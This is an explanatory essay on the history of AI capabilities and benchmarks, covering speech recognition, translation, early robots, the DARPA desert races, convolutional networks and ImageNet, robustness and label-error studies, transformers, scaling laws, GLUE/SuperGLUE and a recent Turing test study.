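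Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 what text from a two-word model looks like. He picked a word from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he met the word again, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated this with the new word. One result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Most neighbouring words fit together, but the passage isn't about anything.

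### Dictation and statistical translation

Although n-gram models produced poor text, they were useful for choosing between candidates that another program had proposed. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound similar, and word counts favour the first. Dictation programs combined such counts with statistical models of sound.

In 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate without pausing between words. Under good conditions, and after adjusting to one speaker's voice, such programs got about 95% of words right, but correcting the errors was slow. In 1999 Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues at IBM tested new users of three dictation programs. The users copied text at 13.6 correct words a minute by voice and 32.5 by keyboard. Telephone conversations were harder to transcribe. In 2004 IBM's research system got about 15% of the words wrong, roughly three times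 the human error rate.

Translation also improved once researchers stopped writing the rules by hand. IBM's statistical system learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both French and English. It estimated which English words tended to correspond to which French ones, and used an n-gram model to favour word sequences that read like English. In an early test, which Brown and colleagues published in 1990, the system had a vocabulary of only about 1,000 English words, and 48% of its 73 translations were acceptable.

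The collections of text then grew. Prószéky writes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that they changed machine translation in the 1990s, after adding knowledge of grammar and meaning had improved it less than researchers expected. In a 2005 US government evaluation, Google's statistical system had the best results for translating Arabic and Chinese news into English. It scored about 0.51 for Arabic on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human versions. BLEU is not a percentage of correct sentences, and a translation can score well even if it omits a "not". Still, a reader who knew no Arabic could often learn what an article was about from the unedited translation.

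### Robots that moved and handled things

Industrial robots succeeded early because they did not need to see. In 1961 General Motors installed the first Unimate, a heavy hydraulic arm, in New Jersey to remove hot castings from a machine. Workers moved the arm through the job once and stored the positions on a magnetic drum, and the arm then repeated them.

Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI in California developed between 1966 and 1972, could plan its own actions. Its planning program listed what had to be true before each action and what the action would change. To get a box into the next room, the program found an action that would put the box there, such as pushing it through the door. It then looked for actions that would meet the conditions for pushing, such as moving next to the box. The Logic Theorist used the same backward search to find proofs.

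In 1970 *Life* magazine called the robot Shakey the first electronic person. The magazine also quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Shakey had no arm and could move objects only by pushing them. It worked in rooms that its builders had furnished with large, plain blocks, because its vision system could handle little else.

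Other groups worked on robot hands. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971* named visually controlled manipulation as an immediate goal. Winograd recalled that researchers at MIT in that period were trying to calculate the right coordinates and pick something up reliably, mostly with wooden blocks. In 1973, a robot at Edinburgh called Freddy could sort a heap of wooden parts and assemble them into a toy car. If it could not recognise anything in the heap, it pushed its hand through to spread the parts out. But Freddy could build only with parts its operators had already shown it.

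By the 1980s researchers had a good theory of how to hold an object. When two fingertips press on a flat object from opposite sides, friction lets each finger push at an angle without slipping, up to a limit that depends on the materials. Van-Duc Nguyen showed that if the line between the fingertips stays within this limit at both ends, a hard enough squeeze can resist a push or twist in any direction within the plane. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees, so on a block 6 cm wide, one fingertip can be almost 3 cm out of line with the other.

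A robot can use the theory of grasping only if it knows the object's shape, position and friction. Engineers could supply these for a machined part, but for a crumpled shirt or an unfamiliar mug the robot would have had to get them from cameras, and computer vision was not good enough. Researchers usually tested their methods on their own objects or in simulation, so there is no grasping score from before 2005 to compare with image-recognition scores on Caltech-101.

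### The desert races

Robots improved sooner at driving than at handling objects. In 1979 Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart crossed a 20-metre room full of chairs without hitting any, but it took about five hours because it stopped after each metre for 10 to 15 minutes to process pictures. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States. A person worked the accelerator and brake, and the clear lane markings on highways made steering easier.

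In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course in under ten hours. None of the 15 starters finished. The best vehicle covered about 5% of the course, which was 7.5 miles according to DARPA (2014) and 7.3 according to Sebastian Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*.

Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a different 132-mile course. Stanley, the entry from Thrun's team at Stanford, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

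The course had changed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better software, but the improvement was too large to be luck. Thrun credits machine learning and probabilistic models, which helped Stanley interpret unreliable sensor readings. For example, Stanley's lasers could identify safe ground only about 22 metres ahead, which was too short a distance for high speeds, so the software learned the colour of that ground and searched the camera picture for the same colour further away. It kept relearning as the road changed.

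The race tested only part of driving. Thrun explains in *Stanley* that DARPA supplied the route as 2,935 points, about one every 70 metres, along with speed limits and the width of the corridor. The vehicles had to find the road surface and avoid obstacles, but they did not have to choose a route or deal with ordinary traffic. Driving well also means avoiding contact with objects, so the result is little evidence about how well robots could manipulate them.

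### How far the exceptions weaken the savant picture

By the late 1990s, computers could read handwritten digits and detect faces well enough for practical use. Both are ordinary acts of perception, so the savant profile was already out of date if it means that computers had no useful ability in ordinary tasks. Dictation and translation programs are harder to dismiss as special cases because they handled almost any subject.

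Before 2005, no computer system for vision or language combined high accuracy with a wide range of possible answers. The most accurate systems chose from very few answers, either identifying one of ten digits or deciding whether an image showed a face. Computers made far more mistakes than people when there were many possible answers, as in recognising the objects in Caltech-101, transcribing telephone speech and translating. Even the accurate systems were narrow, and the one that read cheques could not read a letter.

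The methods were less narrow than the systems built with them. Engineers could train a face detector to find cars by giving it different pictures, whereas Mycin's rules about bacteria were useless for any other subject. Cheque reading, face detection, dictation, statistical translation and part of Stanley's driving all depended on learning from many examples.

The comparison of computers to savants is most accurate for manipulation. The robot Freddy came closest to being an exception, but it worked with only a few familiar wooden parts. Researchers could train programs on 60,000 labelled digits and decades of bilingual parliamentary debates, but they had no comparable record of hands picking things up.

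## Benchmark evidence on vision

Researchers used learning methods to read digits and detect faces before 2005, and later applied them to pictures of almost anything. Most of the networks behind this change were convolutional, like the digit reader LeNet-5, but had far more weights and were trained on far more pictures.

### Convolution

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In a convolution, it slides a smaller grid of weights, called a *filter*, over the picture. At each position it multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds the products.

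Suppose that this is part of a black-and-white picture, with 9 for bright and 1 for dark:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The filter has two rows, each with the weights −1 and +1, so it subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right. Over columns 1 and 2 of the top two rows, the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Over columns 3 and 4 of the same rows, it is −1 + 9 − 1 + 9 = 16. The twelve possible positions give these results:

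| Rows under the filter | Columns 1–2 | Columns 2–3 | Columns 3–4 | Columns 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The high values mark the left edge of the bright patch. At the bottom, only half of the filter covers the edge, so the value drops to 8.

The filter uses the same four weights everywhere, so if the patch moved one column to the right, the high values would move with it, and the network would not have to learn the new position separately. This is how a convolutional network builds in the assumption that a shifted cat is still a cat. It also needs fewer weights, since connecting each of the 20 numbers in the picture to each of the 12 results separately would take 240 weights instead of four.

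Training sets the weights, so people don't have to specify in advance that the network should detect edges. After a convolution, the network typically replaces negative results with 0. It may also keep only the largest result in each small block, which makes a feature's exact position matter less.

The next layer applies filters to these results instead of to the picture. Suppose a second filter, with two +1s above two −1s, also gives 16 along the patch's bottom edge. A unit in the next layer could add the left-edge value at one position to the bottom-edge value one step down and to the right, subtract 20, and replace a negative total with 0. Along the left edge alone, the total is 16 + 0 − 20, which becomes 0. At the patch's lower left corner, it is 16 + 16 − 20 = 12, so the two layers together can detect a corner, which neither filter can do alone.

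Researchers long described convolutional networks as detecting edges in the first layer, with later layers combining corners and curves into wheels and windows, and then combining those into cars. The first step is easy to confirm, because the first filters of trained networks respond mostly to edges and blobs of colour. It proved harder to establish whether later layers recognise whole shapes.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

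Li Fei-Fei, one of the creators of Caltech-101, led the construction of a much larger collection called ImageNet. By 2014 it held 14 million labelled pictures in almost 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered the pictures.

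The ImageNet researchers took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and entered them in several image search engines. Each search returned only a few hundred pictures, so they also searched with a broader word added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture showed the object. Several people voted on each picture, and difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than easier ones such as "cat".

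In 2012 the organisers gave contestants 1.28 million labelled pictures for training and withheld the labels of another 100,000 for the test. The categories included 120 breeds of dog. A program could give five answers for each picture, and its *top-five error* was the share of pictures for which none matched the label. This rule allowed for pictures that showed several objects but had only one label. A program that guessed at random would have a top-five error of 99.5%.

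AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with a top-five error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. AlexNet had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and that a single network had an error of 18.2%, still 8 points better than the runner-up.

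The result surprised many vision researchers, who believed people had to design vision systems by hand. Around that time, a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to deep networks.

| Contest entry | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% |
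| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 6.7% |
| ResNet, 2015 | 3.57% |

Microsoft Research developed ResNet, the 2015 winner. Its deepest version had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. ResNet's winning result also came from averaging the predictions of several networks.

### Data, processors and training methods

Common explanations for the fall in error are more labelled pictures, faster processors and better ways of training. Every contestant in 2012 had the same 1.28 million training pictures, so labelled data cannot by itself explain AlexNet's lead. But AlexNet probably could not have worked without so many pictures. Even with them, it tended to memorise its training set. Krizhevsky's team countered this by training on random patches of the pictures and their mirror images. Without this, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also trained one network on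 all 15 million pictures in ImageNet at the time, and then tuned it for the contest. Its error was 16.6%, against 18.2% for the basic version, although it also had an extra layer.

The evidence on graphics processors is less direct. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two of them. If they made computing ten times faster, as Bengio estimated, the same training would have taken about two months without them, and each failed experiment would have added another two months. The processors' memory also limited the network's size. Using two processors instead of one, with twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, reduced top-five error by 1.2 points. This measures only the benefit of the second processor, and nobody ran a comparable test without graphics processors.

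Training methods are the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can change one and leave everything else alone. A small test network reached the same training error six times faster when it replaced negative values with 0 instead of using the smooth curves common in older networks. AlexNet also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others.

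The best experiment came with ResNet in 2015. Researchers had already found that adding layers eventually made a network worse, even on its own training pictures. This was strange because the extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged, leaving the network no worse, but the training procedure failed to find that solution.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) solved the problem with shortcuts. A shortcut adds the input *x* of a block of layers to the result *F*(*x*) that the layers compute, so the block outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*. To pass *x* on unchanged, the layers only have to make *F*(*x*) equal to 0, which training can achieve by shrinking their weights.

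They compared networks with and without shortcuts, counting only the first answer:

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error without shortcuts | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Error with shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At each depth, the networks with and without shortcuts had the same number of weights, trained on the same pictures and used almost the same amount of computing. The shortcuts alone therefore cut the 34-layer network's error by 3.5 points.

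Each cause of this progress made the others more useful, so it makes little sense to estimate each one's share. A faster training method has much the same effect as a faster processor, and a larger network helps only if there are enough pictures to train it.

### The human comparison

ResNet's 3.57% was lower than the figure usually given for human error, 5.1%, but that figure comes from one person. Russakovsky's team had two people take the test. The first practised on 500 pictures and labelled 1,500 test pictures, at about one a minute, with a top-five error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000.

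The first person labelled 1,500 pictures, so the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is about 4% to 6%. This interval doesn't account for differences between people, which were evidently large. On the 204 pictures that both people labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. A more practised person, or two people working together, might therefore have had an error rate well below 5.1%.

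*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), from the same Microsoft group as ResNet, was the first paper to report an error rate below 5.1%. The paper warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The contest rewarded knowledge of 120 dog breeds, which most people don't have.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a year-long study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people and accepted any label that correctly described a picture. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object categories, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures gathered in the same way.

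*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that models scored lower on the new pictures than on the old ones, while people scored about the same on both. So the new pictures were not harder to recognise, and the models relied too much on details of the original set. On this evidence, machines matched people at the ImageNet task around 2020 rather than in 2015, and were still worse at recognising ordinary objects.

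### Unusual views, backgrounds and textures

Other researchers altered pictures in ways that hardly bother people. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated 3D computer models of objects that networks easily recognised in their usual positions. The networks misclassified 97% of the possible poses. AlexNet and a ResNet also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. All three networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and people rarely photograph objects from unusual angles, such as a fire engine from underneath.

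Backgrounds also helped networks more than they should have. The best entries in the early ImageNet contests correctly named 96.4% of very large objects, such as mosques and boathouses, but correctly located only 73.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that the entries were using the surroundings to identify these objects. In 2020 Kai Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds and, for up to 88% of the pictures, could find one that made a network answer wrongly. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less.

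The longest argument was about texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet.

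Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels square, too small to show much more than textures such as fur or brickwork. Its five guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A program could therefore do fairly well at ImageNet without recognising any large shapes.

The networks' preference for texture over shape came from the training images, not from convolution itself. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these, the same kind of network classified images by shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted.

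Later work suggested that the preference for texture was weaker than it first seemed. The elephant skin had covered the background as well as the cat, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that the preference shrank steadily as the background faded to white. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

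Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two kinds against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, so it can't have depended mainly on texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, while people kept 76% with the finer grid. The network apparently relied on recognisable parts, such as an ear or a wheel, which are intermediate between edges and whole objects, but relied little on how those parts fitted together.

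Modern training raised the 28% to 62%, and a newer convolutional network reached 65%. Changing the training data brought an even larger improvement. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their own homes, with household objects at odd angles and in odd places. A ResNet that identified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly scored 32.6% on ObjectNet. Some of ObjectNet's labels were doubtful, but a substantial drop remained after researchers allowed for this. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions, equalled the ResNet's 76.2% on ImageNet and scored 72.3% on ObjectNet.

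### Wrong labels

By 2020, many of the remaining ImageNet errors came from problems with the labels. Pictures often show several things, and some categories overlap. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures, a public set that researchers use to compare systems, for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Recent gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old. But at least some of the gains were real. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), ordinary people judged the models' answers, and more accurate models also made fewer blatant mistakes.

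*When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining mistakes of a few top models on ImageNet. Its reviewers judged that nearly half were not mistakes, but that 40% were obviously wrong.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all the validation pictures again. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. They also found that a third of the pictures needed more than one label, and that 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. ImageNet's creators had checked 1,500 test pictures and found only five errors. The two teams checked different pictures, and the later team put in far more effort. For example, it changed one snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

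The best classifier in their comparison, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. Their figures imply that for at least a third of the mislabelled pictures, EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the old label. With 1,000 categories to choose from, that many matches can't be chance, so EVA-02 had learned some of the mistakes that ImageNet's labellers tended to make.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

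ImageNet classifiers are still narrow systems, since they can only choose from a fixed set of labels. Models such as GPT-5.4 accept pictures and text and reply in words. In the usual design, a vision network turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and a language model processes these lists along with the words of the question.

These general models are worse than specialists at ImageNet. GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% on Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels. On pictures that contained only one category and had the wrong original label, however, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time, compared with 36% for the specialist EVA-02. GPT-5.4 can also read a sign, explain a chart or describe what is odd about a photograph, without separate training for each task. No program could do this in 2005, and ImageNet scores don't measure it.

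*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some with pictures and some with text alone. One question shows mugs of coffee and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

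The average for the same five models fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Much of the fall is due to compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

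Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with those about text and symbols, probably because a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture then reasons from the wrong number. The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involved pictures, so it doesn't directly measure how much worse the models were at seeing.

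Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. The test therefore makes models look less reliable than they would be on easy questions chosen at random. It is good evidence that particular weaknesses exist, but it cannot show how often people will run into them.

Counting is a persistent weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions about pictures, again easy for people, on tasks ranging from reading text to following lines. The best of eight models got 65.6% right overall and 27.5% on counting, even with three tries at each question. This is much lower than the scores on Humanity's First Exam, but the two tests differ in how their questions were chosen and in their mix of subjects.

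### What a benchmark can show about seeing

A higher benchmark score is good evidence of improvement at that task if the pictures stay the same and the system has not trained on them. ImageNet error fell from 26.2% to 3.57% in three years, far too much for luck or faulty labels to explain. But the score was a poor predictor of performance on ObjectNet, and researchers had to change the pictures to find out whether a network relied on shapes, parts or backgrounds.

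Scores on questions about pictures are harder to interpret, because the questions require language, reasoning and general knowledge as well as vision. A model may answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions without the picture. If the score hardly falls, the test measures something other than vision.

When researchers make a harder test by collecting the pictures that models get wrong, they also collect pictures whose labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult cases, have an incorrect label, so even a model that saw perfectly would be marked wrong on many of them.

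Nearly all of these benchmarks also use still photographs and require answers in words. A model can pass by naming a mug without estimating how far away the handle is or which way it points, but a robot needs both estimates to pick the mug up.

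## Benchmark evidence on language generation

Language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, improved a few years later than image classifiers. Programs that counted word sequences could already generate text this way in the 1990s, but badly.

### Perplexity

The standard measure of prediction is *perplexity*. It depends on the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that a model gave to the *n* words that actually came next:

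perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

The two-word model described earlier gave "the mouse ate the cheese" a probability of 1/36. It made five predictions after the opening "the": "mouse", "ate", "the", "cheese" and the end of the sentence. Its perplexity is therefore 36^(1/5), or about 2.05, which means its average uncertainty was about that of a choice between two equally likely words. A better model might use the word "ate" to give "cheese" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/6. The sentence's probability would then be 1/12 and the perplexity about 1.64.

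Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every word with certainty. The example isn't a fair test, because the sentence was in the two-word model's collection. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the *loss*. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4.

### Word vectors and recurrent networks

Neural language models replace each word with a *word vector*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns about "cat" largely carries over to "kitten". A program that counts words learns nothing about "kitten" from sentences about cats. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that used word vectors in 2003.

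In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google found a way to produce word vectors with much less computation. In a famous example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because the usual search excludes the three input words. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king".

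Word vectors don't solve the problem of linking distant words. In "The keys that my brother left on the table are", the verb depends on a word eight places back. A *recurrent network* reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers at each step, so in principle "keys" can still affect the prediction of "are". In practice, the correction that training sends back shrinks at every step. If each step passes on 90% of it, only about 0.5% remains after 50 words. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, reduced this shrinkage with gates that control what the network keeps and what it overwrites.

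The best evidence that neural networks predict text better than counting models comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A good five-word counting model had a perplexity of 141. In 2012 Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig reported 125 for a recurrent network, and in 2014 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues reached 78 with a large LSTM. All three models learned from the same text of slightly under a million words, so the improvement came from the method, not from more data.

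Translation also improved in 2016, when Google replaced its statistical system with a recurrent network that cut translation errors by about 60% in a test on simple, isolated sentences. But recurrent networks were slow to train because they have to process words in order, whereas graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once.

### Attention and the transformer

The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), drops the running list and lets every position use the other words directly. For each word, the network multiplies the word's vector by learned weights to produce three new lists: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares one word's query with every word's key to decide how much of each value to use:

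Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key. Suppose a model must continue "dogs near Sam" with either "bark" or "barks". The query for "Sam" is (2, 0, 0, 1). To score a word, the model multiplies matching entries of the query and the word's key and adds the products. The key for "dogs" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so its score is 2×2 + 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. Each key has four entries, so the model divides the scores by √4 = 2.

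| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | +1 |
| near | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Sam | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | −1 |

The *softmax* turns scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so "dogs" gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 2.72) = 0.665. The value here is a single number, positive for a plural noun and negative for a singular one. The output is 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × (−1) = 0.42. Because this is positive, later layers can favour "bark", whereas a model that used only the word "Sam" would favour "barks".

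Without the division by 2, "dogs" would have received 87% of the weight. With long keys, the raw scores can become so large that one word receives nearly all the weight, which makes the gradients used in training very small.

A real transformer runs several such comparisons in parallel in each layer and stacks many layers. It also adds information about word order, which the formula omits. In a language model, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words. Training sets all the weights; nobody assigns a number the meaning "plural".

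Mixing in other words' values also gives a word a different vector in different sentences. This helps prevent mistakes like the one that turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics" in the 1960s.

The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that calculating attention weights involves no sequential processing, so a transformer can handle all the words of a passage at once during training. The transformer also adds each attention block's input to its output, the same kind of shortcut ResNet uses, instead of using the gates found in recurrent networks. It still generates text sequentially, because each new piece depends on the one before.

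### GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws

In 2019 OpenAI trained a transformer called GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, on text from the web. Its best-known sample, which OpenAI picked from ten attempts, was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The story read smoothly but contradicted itself by calling the unicorns "four-horned".

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights. On the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 36 and GPT-3 about 20.5, both without training on the collection's own articles. These models were trained on far more text than the earlier LSTM, so the fall in perplexity from 78 combines the effects of design, size and data.

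*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, also tested whether readers could recognise the model's writing. About 80 people read short news articles and judged whether a journalist or GPT-3 had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. When a deliberately bad model replaced GPT-3, they were right 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. Accuracy was also 52% for GPT-3 articles of about 500 words. The test measured style more than factual accuracy, since readers could not tell which details were invented.

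OpenAI was willing to train such a large model partly because its researchers had found that loss falls predictably with scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) related it to the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the computing used in training (or the number of weights, or the amount of text), and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes the usual interpretation, which is that text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't reliably predict which of two suitable words a writer will choose.

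The 2020 paper, which used no floor, put the exponent α at about 0.05 for computing. At that value, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much computing. This explains why companies kept building larger models and why each improvement took so much more computing than the last.

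In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law to show how to divide computing between a larger model and more text:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of text pieces in training. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that the second term is the error from the network's limited size and that training takes about 6*ND* calculations. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion pieces, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The term for limited text is about four times the term for limited size, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion pieces, and the formula gives it a lower loss of 1.94.

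*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the loss of ordinary next-word models still followed approximate power laws over the range tested. But a small fall in loss can produce no visible change on one task and a large change on another.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Other benchmarks tested whether models could use what they read. GLUE (2018) combined nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. By 2021, according to *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), the human average of 87.1 ranked sixteenth on the leaderboard, which Microsoft's DeBERTa model led with 90.8.

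Researchers had already released a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE* (2019). When it launched in May 2019, the best model scored nearly 20 points below people. The largest gap, 35 points, was on a task named after Terry Winograd, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences like the one about the councilmen and the women. The benchmark's creators expected the gaps to be hard to close. The DeBERTa model passed the human average less than 20 months after the launch, scoring 89.9 against 89.8, as *DeBERTa* (2020) reports.

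*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a higher average did not mean better performance on every task. People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's narrow lead depended on a reading task in which a question could have several correct answers, and people found all of them only 51.9% of the time. Without that task, people would have led by about 1.2 points. Calling DeBERTa "superhuman" therefore overstated the result, though the improvement was real. On the pronoun task, it scored 95.9%, against 100% for people.

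DeBERTa had been trained on examples of each task. GPT-3 was given only 32 solved examples in its input, with no change to its weights, and averaged 71.8. It scored 92.0% at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but 49.4% at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 could attempt all eight tasks without retraining, which matters more than its low average, and by that standard it was no longer a narrow system.

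### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through a website that pays research participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. The program's replies arrived after a delay that imitated typing time.

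Some models received only the rules and background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, an instruction to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, gives very short answers and knows little about the world.

| Program | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
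| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A program that judges could not tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above that in both groups, so judges chose it over real people more often than not. The test included ELIZA, a template program from 1966, to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. ELIZA's score of 23% seems high, but some judges picked it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

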